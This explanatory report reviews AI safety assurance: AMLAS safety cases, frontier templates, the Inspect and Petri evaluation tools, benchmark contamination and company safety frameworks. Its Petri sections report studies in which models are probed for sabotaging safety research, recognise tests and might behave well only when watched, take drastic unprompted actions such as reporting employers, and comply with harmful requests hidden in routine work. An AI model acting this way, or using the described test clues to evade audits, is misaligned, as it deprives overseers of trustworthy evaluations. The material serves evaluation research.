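| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

In the internal test, nearly all the false detections were cones and spheres that the model had classified as people, and the anomaly detector rejected every one. Most of the false detections that remained on the verification data were distant children. The model had detected them, and braking would have been the right response, but its boxes were too loose to count as correct in the test.

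AMLAS requires separate data for development and testing, which made the failure hard to miss. It deserves less credit for the remedy, because the anomaly detector was the research project's main contribution and the team would probably have built it anyway. Also, nobody built a version of SMIRK without AMLAS for comparison.

Other improvements have a clearer link to the process. The team held a formal review of its requirements as evidence for stage 2, and the reviewers added a requirement that SMIRK recognise pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. During development, the team found that the anomaly detector could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders at close range. The team switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away and recorded the problem in an error log required by the version of AMLAS it was using.

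The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to 3 before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). In 13 scenarios with objects instead of people, SMIRK correctly did not brake.

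Both collisions count as passes because the top-level safety requirement is for SMIRK to brake when a collision is imminent, but not to stop in time. Teams using AMLAS take the safety requirements as given, so they can complete every stage without asking whether braking too late to avoid a collision is acceptable.

### What outsiders can find in the results

The anomaly detector reduced false detections but missed more pedestrians, and readers can work out from the published tables who those pedestrians were. On the verification data, the detector caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were images of a construction worker, the only adult man in that data. Another 203 were of the child and 13 were of the adult woman.

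The development images contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the detector probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar. If each of the three people in the verification data appeared in about a third of the close-range images, SMIRK missed the construction worker roughly 8% of the time. That rate does not break the 7% limit, which applies to all pedestrians together, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement to recognise people whatever they look like. Borg and colleagues had named children as the most problematic group and checked that SMIRK met its limits for them.

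Another problem is that the written requirement and the results table set different limits. The requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one of five consecutive images at most 1% of the time, but the table allows 3%. The complete system scored 2.3% on the verification data, which is within the table's limit but over the requirement's. One of the limits may be a mistake, but the independent testers concluded that SMIRK had met every requirement.

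These problems support the argument that publication helps people find errors, since an outsider could not have found either in a summary. They are also a warning about templates, because a team that checked far more than most still had both problems after completing all 34 items.

A template can also spread numbers meant only as illustrations. AMLAS leaves the figures blank, but its guidance includes worked examples, and SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy within 80 metres came from one of them. Borg and colleagues checked that the figure suited their system. A busier team might skip that check and turn an example into a safety standard without meaning to.

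### What made publication difficult

The companies in the project were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were liable for SMIRK. Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can stop a research project completely. As a compromise, they removed most of the information about which partner had done what and added disclaimers. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, says on the *SMIRK* home page that the system must never be used in a real vehicle and that users take on all the risk.

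Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the compromise makes the study harder to judge, because readers cannot tell who did each part. It is also discouraging for anyone hoping that companies will publish safety cases for real products, since the compromise was made even for SMIRK, which has never been on a road and could not have injured anybody.

Storage and upkeep were less dramatic problems but may last longer. The 185 gigabytes of images were far too large for GitHub, which hosts the code and recommends keeping each project under 5 gigabytes. The nonprofit that agreed to store them has to keep paying for the space. Grants for this kind of research usually end with the project, even if people still use the results, and upkeep then often depends on one enthusiast.

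The team tried to avoid this by giving the code to RISE, naming the department responsible for it and publishing rules for outside contributions. But the installation instructions specify Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023, so anyone who wants to build on SMIRK will probably have to update it first.

### Other uses of AMLAS

Most of the other detailed public examples involve people who helped write AMLAS. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first complete use without any of the method's inventors, although they invited the York team to give them a workshop. SMIRK is therefore good evidence that outsiders can apply AMLAS with some help, but weaker evidence that they can apply it from the document alone.

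Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, also led its use on a satellite system that detects wildfires. The safety argument dealt with two dangers, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and traced how each stage controlled them. The space company Craft Prospect worked on the project, which used a simulated mission. The company's head of autonomous systems says it now uses AMLAS in its work on other space technology. This is a better sign of adoption than the original study because the company chose to keep using AMLAS.

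Two more of the authors, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, took part in both of the main medical studies. One concerned the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first two stages were the hardest because doctors often cannot be certain which dose is right. Clinicians, engineers and machine-learning developers had to agree on what would count as unsafe treatment before they could write requirements, which they then used to constrain how the model learned.

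The other study concerned software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. It is the most advanced example because the software is in clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, the team discovered dangers that nobody had listed at the design stage. For instance, the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then revised its analysis of what could go wrong. Paterson and colleagues do not report whether the revision prevented any harm to patients.

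Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has also supported official guidance from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Health Service in England, as well as ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI safety in road vehicles. "Supported" could mean anything from a mention to a large contribution. The health example is the strongest, because the NHS published a supplement for people who use AMLAS in healthcare.

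On the method's home page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy makes the broader claim that industries across the globe have used it. The centre supports this with three papers (the SMIRK, wildfire and sepsis studies) and a quotation from Craft Prospect. Actual use may well be wider than this evidence shows, since companies seldom publish their safety cases. The centre also offers a free Microsoft Visio tool that assembles the safety case automatically and shows users how much they have left to do, which is unlikely to ease concerns about form-filling.

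### Whether users have improved the method

Advocates of openness hope that users will improve what they adopt, but there is little evidence that AMLAS's users have done so. Its last stage has changed since SMIRK's team used it. The outputs no longer include the error log, where the team recorded the close-range problem. They now include a log of assumptions about the equipment and a report on whether the real equipment matches them. Paterson and colleagues don't explain the change, so it can't be attributed to users. They do draw on the prostate cancer project to argue that teams should keep monitoring a component and its surroundings after deployment.

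*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, another free document, is a clearer example. It is published by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for people who work on safety-critical systems, and the 2022 edition lists what changed and why. After people had applied the previous edition to several projects, the authors reworded one objective to say that a team must define acceptably safe behaviour. Experience showed that this made another objective unnecessary, so they deleted it. They also clarified two confusing terms.

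These changes are small, and new research accounted for more of the revisions, including longer discussions of 14 objectives. The Safety Critical Systems Club still did not consider its objectives "proven through use". But AMLAS would benefit from a change history like this, which takes almost no effort to write and shows later users which parts of the guidance have worked in real projects.

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as images with the stop signs marked. It has also been applied to the AI Clinician, which learned from rewards, but Paterson and colleagues say the method needs further work for such systems. They also leave open how to set precise safety targets and how to justify the choice of data. Most of the published uses are research case studies, and they are still evaluating how well the method works.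 They did not design it for large language models, so frontier developers need a different method.

### Two templates for frontier models

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a cyber inability template, which developers can use to argue from low scores on test tasks that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. A developer has to defend the choice of tasks, the list of possible attacks, and the test conditions, such as which tools the model may use. A low score proves little if the testers withheld a tool that the model needed, or if the list omits the most dangerous kind of attack. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers already run such tests but often leave the argument behind them unstated. The template makes developers write it down. The researchers describe the template as a proof of concept and accept that the specifics are uncertain.

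Another limit, which matters more each year, is that the template works only for models that are bad at hacking. No developer could honestly complete it for a model such as Claude Mythos Preview. The developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards or access restrictions were strong enough, which requires a different template.

Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, published a broader set in 2026. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the parts of a safety case into types. A claim, for example, can state that a system is safe outright, that it is safe within certain limits, or that it lacks the ability to do harm. They then offer four patterns for situations that traditional safety cases handle badly:

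- **Testing keeps revealing new abilities.** The developer restricts how people can use the system, explains and fixes each danger it finds, and shows that the remaining risk is below a limit.
- **Nobody knows the right answers.** The developer compares the system with the people or software it will replace.
- **The system keeps changing.** After each update, the developer compares the new version with the old one and watches for measurements that cross a warning level.
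- **There are several safety thresholds.** The developer shows that the system meets them and explains which ones take priority if they conflict.

A developer can combine these patterns. A chatbot's safety case might use the first for jailbreaks, the second to compare the chatbot with a human helpdesk and the third for monthly updates.

Lee and colleagues include one case study, their own. In a government pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. Bids have no correct score, so the researchers measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent with each other. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI. The researchers had sensibly not trained the AI on past decisions, since that might have made it agree with people for the wrong reasons. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the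 AI reviewer.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. A gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than one bid in 200. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, or both be unfair to the same bidders. The top-level claim covers safety, fairness and reliability, but Lee and colleagues report figures only for inconsistency. Their second test would pass the AI at any inconsistency rate below 5%, so a reviewer clearly worse than a human could have passed. The template does make it easy to see that the claim is broader than the evidence, because it puts the two close together.

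### Whether frontier developers use them

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that, by November 2025, several leading frontier developers referred to safety cases in their safety frameworks. When a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, these companies use "safety cases or equivalent analysis" to justify the protections they choose. But Bengio and colleagues describe adoption as limited and inconsistent, and note that people still dispute whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI.

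"Equivalent analysis" could mean anything from a complete argument under another name to a few pages of test results with a reassuring conclusion. Bengio and colleagues also cite research that found companies' evaluation reports hard to interpret because they leave out details. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a company has made the kind of argument a template calls for.

Evidence that anyone used these particular templates is even harder to find. Bengio and colleagues do not say which templates the companies worked from, if any. At least one frontier developer, Google DeepMind, has written and published a full safety case, but it addresses scheming rather than the danger covered by the cyber template. The most visible users of the cyber template are other researchers, including Lee and colleagues, who chose it as one of nine starting papers for their review. Lee and colleagues'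 own set of templates is newer, and the only use they report is the pilot with the contract bids.

The lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody has used the templates, because a company could fill one in and keep the result private. A safety case that resembles a template would not prove much either. Developers were already running cyber tests before Goemans and colleagues explained how to connect them in an argument, so a company could produce a similar argument without having read the template. Developers could settle the matter most simply by naming the template they started from and listing what they changed, which would reveal very little about their models.

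A safety case may need updating after it is finished. The prostate cancer team revised its analysis when new dangers appeared in use, but Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that even leading firms with safety frameworks often have no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. A frontier developer without such a system could keep relying on a safety case that its own incidents had already disproved.

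## Shared test software: who uses it and whether public tests stay informative

Adoption of test software is easier to track than adoption of safety case templates, because organisations that run evaluations often name the tools they use. The best-documented examples are Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free toolkit, and Petri, which began at Anthropic. However, published test questions may already be in a model's training data, a problem that templates mostly avoid.

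### Inspect

Inspect gives a model tasks and tools, such as a command line, then records its actions and scores the result. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* reports that within months of Inspect's release in May 2024, it had more than 50 contributors, including some from other governments' safety institutes and frontier AI companies. By June 2026 it had more than 240 contributors, and the companion collection, Inspect Evals, had grown from dozens of evaluations to over 200.

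These figures show that many people outside the institute think Inspect is worth improving. They don't show how many people use it, and they count someone who corrected a typo the same as someone who spent a month on a new feature.

Apollo Research is better evidence, because it gave up its own software to switch. Apollo tests frontier models and had run tens of thousands of test samples with its own tool. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it decided to build all new evaluations on Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the disadvantages Apollo expected, including weeks of work to convert old tests, slower delivery of new features and less control over the design. Apollo accepted these partly because converting its tests for partners who used other software had been painful. It was also impressed by Inspect's developers, who sometimes added a feature the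 morning after Apollo asked for it. That service came from a capable team working for the British government, and an open licence doesn't guarantee it.

The AI Security Institute later wrote that Apollo had cited features that would have taken Apollo months to build, but Apollo had actually said it expected Inspect to add those features. Apollo seems to have been at least partly right, since the institute reports that other governments now use its sandboxing tools, which isolate an AI agent during a test.

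METR has built a platform called *Inspect Hawk* on top of Inspect. It runs Inspect evaluations on Amazon's cloud, isolates them from one another and stores the results in a database. METR has released Hawk's code and also contributes to Inspect.

On 18 June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems that support testing. Its five layers cover running evaluations, containing untrusted code, controlling and recording calls to AI companies' models, giving researchers a platform to work on, and hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. According to the institute, every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. The announcement came too early to report whether anyone else had used the guide.

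### Keeping a public collection accurate

Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, which then had more than 70 tests. Volunteer engineers joined for five weeks at a time, in groups of five to ten under a project manager, and turned published research into code that anyone could run. They compared their results with the original ones and investigated differences of more than 5%, which were fairly common because researchers often don't publish the exact settings they used.

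Because a full run can be expensive, contributors often tested a random 10–20% of the questions or capped spending at $100, so they could miss rare faults. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a widely used collection could spread to everyone who relies on it. A weak template can spread this way too, but Inspect Evals has maintainers who can correct the original, and users get the correction when they update their software.

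### How Petri works

Inspect Evals consists mostly of tests with fixed questions. Petri, which Anthropic built on Inspect and released in October 2025, uses three AI models and generates much of each test while the test is running.

A researcher first writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the *auditor* model plays a partner in a wealth-management firm who asks an AI adviser for investment recommendations. The auditor invents client files showing that, from tomorrow, the adviser must favour risky investments for every client. The *target*, the model under test, plays the adviser and sees only what the auditor sends. If the target refuses to cooperate, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A *judge* model then reads the transcript, picks out the important passages and scores the target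 on 36 scales, such as deception and self-preservation, so the researcher can go straight to the most worrying transcripts.

Researchers can explore a new idea this way in minutes. In one early study, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report their simulated employer for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

Anthropic warns that the scores depend on which scenarios the researcher includes, so they are rarely useful in absolute terms and are more informative for comparing models. It also found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

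That bias is a reason to use several judges, whoever owns the software. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs and released version 3.0, which lets users modify the auditor and the target separately (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

### What outsiders have contributed to Petri

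*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute used Petri to investigate whether four models would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as helping to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of not being caught.

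They also found standard Petri too unrealistic, because the auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools. To fix this, they intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to its model, and built an imitation of Claude Code for their tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions, it rated the original Petri's transcripts as more like a test 74% of the time.

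Anthropic drew on this work when it revised Petri. The institute and Meridian Labs then developed Dish, an add-on that tests a model inside the real software people use it with (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*). It is therefore much clearer that outsiders have improved Petri than that they have improved AMLAS.

However, these outsiders had close connections to the tools' makers. The institute had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a pre-release copy of Petri, so its early work did not depend on publication. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is a founder of Meridian Labs. Kai Fronsdal, Petri's first author, now works with both the institute and Meridian Labs.

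Publication probably made more difference to researchers without such connections. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, list several studies that used Petri, including an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), another group tested Petri itself by comparing ordinary models with copies that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. With reliable auditors and judges, Petri's "concerning" score separated the two almost perfectly, and ten runs were enough for a stable result. The distinction is easy to make, so this result shows only that Petri meets a minimum requirement for a useful test.

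### When models have seen the answers

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. A good example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after experts had checked them. In each task, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source project and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The industry widely used the results to measure progress, and OpenAI tracks abilities of this kind under its safety framework.

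OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem and the exact fix when given only the task's ID number.

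Keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented this, because the problem reports and fixes were already public in 12 open-source projects, and many developers train models on such projects. To avoid contamination, test authors have to write new tasks and keep them secret.

Many of the tasks were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Most of the faulty tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes or checked for features the description never mentioned. If the other 418 tasks were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

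OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found much less memorisation. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of the apparent harm from making tests public therefore comes from flaws in the tests themselves, which publication lets other people check for.

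A score also depends on the software that runs the test. When the research group Epoch AI, which uses some of Inspect's tools, upgraded its software and raised its usage limits in February 2026, scores on the older benchmark rose significantly. Epoch AI removes the later history of each project and blocks internet access so that models can't look up the human solution. Its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

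In a safety decision, it matters whether a test error makes the model look better or worse. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so on a test of hacking ability it may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. A hacking test that rejects correct answers is more dangerous, because it could support a false claim that the model is too weak to do harm. On a test of good behaviour, contamination is the bigger danger, since the model may have learned to behave well only in the situations it has seen.

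Test authors can make contamination less likely by adding a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that developers can search for so they can exclude the text containing it from training. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that all the fixed public datasets in its alignment assessment had one. But the method relies on every developer filtering for the string, and people who copy a question onto another website may leave it out.

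### When a model recognises the test

Petri's auditor improvises, so a model can't pass by memorising answers. The model may still recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, it will look safer than it is. When Souly and colleagues let models reason before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The models may also have suspected a test in other cases without mentioning it.

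Publishing Petri's scenarios may make this worse if future models train on them, but none of these studies measured that effect. Many of the clues they describe, such as implausible users and fake-looking files, would also let a model recognize a private test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested two ways to remove such clues. The first was a realism classifier, which checks each message the auditor is about to send and requests a rewrite if it seems implausible. The second was to edit the seed instructions by hand to add names and background details, make opportunities for misbehaviour subtler and have them come later. The researchers ran Petri on ten target models with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored every transcript.

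| Change to Petri | Median relative drop in evaluation awareness, Claude models |
|---|---|
| Edited seed instructions | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

A relative drop of 47.3% would reduce a score of 0.20 to about 0.11. If the two changes had worked independently, their combined effect would have been roughly 51%, so they seem to remove mostly different clues. Using several auditors and judges makes it less likely that one model's quirks explain the result. However, the scores reflect only the suspicions a model puts into words. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

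The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among mundane material. A good score could therefore mean that a model noticed the opportunity and declined it, or that it never noticed it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by having the judge record whether the target ever opened the relevant file.

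Other researchers show a model a test transcript beside a real one and ask which is more realistic. If the model can't tell them apart, it should choose the test about half the time. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits of whether models cheat at programming tasks, this raised the share of comparisons in which the test was judged more realistic from 4.6% to 32.8%. However, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a tool for writing convincing user prompts did not make whole audits more realistic.

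In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft four versions of each message. A copy of the target model criticised the drafts, the auditor revised them, and the copy chose the most realistic one.

| Target model | Test judged more realistic, standard Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
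| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even with the improvement, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 identified the test more than nine times in ten. The method also relies on the target model to report which clues reveal the test, so a deceptive model could withhold the best ones.

More realistic audits made some models behave worse and others better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but complied with some that the auditor hid in routine work. GPT-5.5 had received many of its worst scores for drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, in heavy-handed scenarios, and it behaved better in subtler ones. A crude test can therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous, which can mislead even people who use Petri only to compare models.

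The results also vary with the material given to the auditor. When Slater and colleagues supplied a real codebase, the average score for cheating at programming tasks, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one combination of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in cheating when they supplied similar material. Slater and colleagues also tried showing the auditor how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. Scores rose for all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, and giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the rise. A company that says it tested a model with Petri therefore tells the public very little unless it also publishes its settings.

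### Open software with private questions

One remedy is to publish the test software but keep the questions private, a form of tiered disclosure. This works well against contamination if the questions are new. OpenAI now recommends tests that experts write privately, though it says they take a lot of resources. Inspect suits this approach because its users can share improvements to the software without revealing their questions.

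Private questions are harder for outsiders to use. Abbas and colleagues found that there was no standard way to run them without risking leaks and that owners' rules differed, so Inspect Evals had trouble getting results on them. The sealed test of Google's Gemini in August 2026 suggests a technical solution, but one that needs the company's cooperation.

Errors in private questions are also harder to find. Three people reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, and many flaws still got through. A private test with similar flaws could mislead people for years. Its owner could publish each set of questions after replacing it, so outsiders could check the old questions without spoiling the new ones.

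Secrecy does much less to prevent evaluation awareness. Souly and colleagues wrote their own sabotage scenarios, but the models could often distinguish them from real use when asked, partly because the stakes were unusually high. Private records of real use can make a test more convincing, but AI companies have far more of these than anyone else. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its auditor transcripts of its staff's high-stakes work with Claude Code. Ahlqvist and colleagues had to collect 20 Claude Code transcripts from fellows at a research programme to compare their coding audits with real use. A company can therefore build a much more realistic test with Petri than an independent auditor can, even though everyone can download the same version. Companies would probably do more to make outside audits informative by sharing some of these records with trusted auditors than by releasing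 more code.

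## Company safety frameworks: whether good practice spreads

Copying is easier to study in company safety frameworks than in safety case templates, because companies publish their frameworks and usually date each revision. No company had a framework before September 2023, and twelve had one by December 2025. It is harder to tell what the later companies took from the earlier ones, because two frameworks can have the same headings but commit companies to very different things.

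### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would publish similar policies and governments might later write them into law.

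OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a framework soon afterwards. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged both. The timing is consistent with this, but all three companies could have taken the idea from METR.

Clearer evidence of borrowing comes from 2025. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, note that OpenAI's April 2025 framework cites those of Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI seems to have drawn on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing which risks to track closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be sudden or impossible to undo. Meta had published its framework only about ten weeks earlier, so ideas can spread quickly between rivals when it suits them.

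Some safeguards spread too. Anthropic reports that other companies have added filters similar to its own against biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. If-then commitments are supposed to produce this response, although worried companies might have strengthened their protections without them.

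Most of the growth in the number of frameworks followed a promise companies made to governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Over half of the twelve existing frameworks appeared in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had still not published one, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

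METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine define dangerous levels of capability, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to testing thorough enough to reveal a model's full capabilities, and the thresholds mean little without such testing. METR recorded whether each element was present, and a sentence or two in a framework can be enough to count.

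### METR's template for smaller developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best ones. The developer first runs some benchmarks that take few resources, and can carry on as long as its model scores below certain limits and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model fails any of these conditions, a second set of measures applies, with more thorough tests, security requirements and possible halts to development.

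METR's template leaves the limits blank and lists other scores beside them for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 model 33% and GPT-4o 20%. Under the template, the developer commits to a limit well below such scores. The developer also fills in who runs the tests, which committee approves changes to the policy, and which outside auditor receives the results every three to six months.

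The template's comparisons are out of date. It uses early 2024 as its example of the frontier, and a serious new general-purpose model would now probably exceed those limits immediately. Its developer would then need the second set of measures, which METR warns may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models. The developer could enter higher limits instead, but the template would restrain it less. Other parts of the template are less dated, including its requirements for a public changelog and an annual outside audit. Few of the twelve companies promise such an audit.

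G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, says that it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". METR therefore helped a smaller developer outside the leading group, but this doesn't show that G42 started from the template. Other companies could have used the template without saying so.

METR has since written a fuller example, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. An earlier draft came as an editable file in English, French and Chinese, so it was easy to copy.

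### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it never mentions the subject and 100% if it is exemplary, and "we will" scores higher than "we may". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

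The scores are low partly because the standard is high, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative. The researchers took the best score any of the twelve had earned on each criterion and combined these scores into a single imaginary framework. Suppose there were only two companies and two criteria, having a risk committee and running safety drills. If each company met a different criterion, each would score 50% and could reach 100% by copying the other.

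| Part of the framework | Median company | Best company | Best published practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and security | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
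| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The gap is widest on governance, where some of the best practices come from unexpected companies. G42 has the only fully developed risk committee, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores as well as OpenAI on board oversight. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the leading developers, although those five could have read the other companies' frameworks at any time.

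The role of risk officer did not spread as widely as capability thresholds did. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. When SaferAI scored the frameworks about two years later, nine of the twelve companies got zero on whether they had an executive risk officer. Many of them had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, including its capability thresholds, so they probably knew about the post.

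A company can also drop a practice it introduced. OpenAI's 2023 trial version of its safety framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk. The current version no longer includes that commitment, and no company now scores above 10% on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet.

The combined framework scores only 28% on risk analysis, the same as OpenAI's own, so OpenAI would gain almost nothing there by copying its rivals. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet for tasks such as setting a tolerable level of risk from a frontier model. Governance methods do exist, and banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. AI companies that lack them have mostly had the chance to copy them, but may have decided that the drawbacks of giving someone the power to delay a launch outweigh the benefits.

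This is fairly good evidence that publication alone has not spread good practice, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The 51% figure is probably a little high, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion also selects the scorers' most generous judgements. Many of the frameworks were also new, so companies had had little time to learn from one another.

SaferAI also has an interest in one of the results. It discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and second on governance. Direct help may spread good practice better than publication does, but SaferAI's scores are not the best evidence for that. The paper gives G42's governance score as 38% in one place and 42% in another, so small differences between companies' scores don't mean much.

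### Written promises and actual conduct

SaferAI scored what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, a short standard description of a model that often includes test results. Published model cards vary in detail, sometimes even between models from the same company, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues left them out of the scores. Companies with weaker models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they face less pressure to carry them out.

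Anthropic has published some of its own lapses. After the first year of its policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three to six months to avoid rushed work, as Anthropic (2026) records in its version history. The lapses were small and Anthropic chose which ones to report, but readers could not have learned about them from the policy alone.

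Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary promises by AI companies, which found that the companies kept them unevenly. They did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at securing model weights. Weight security is also one of the most common subjects in the frameworks, so a framework that covers it is weak evidence that the company's weights are secure.

Reports about past conduct have a similar weakness. The OECD reviewed 20 organisations that take part in the G7's voluntary reporting scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of them combine numerical measures with expert judgement, but few disclose their full methods. A small developer that read these reports would learn which practices larger companies use, but often not how to carry them out.

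### Commitments that weakened in revision

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and some of the changes lowered their scores.

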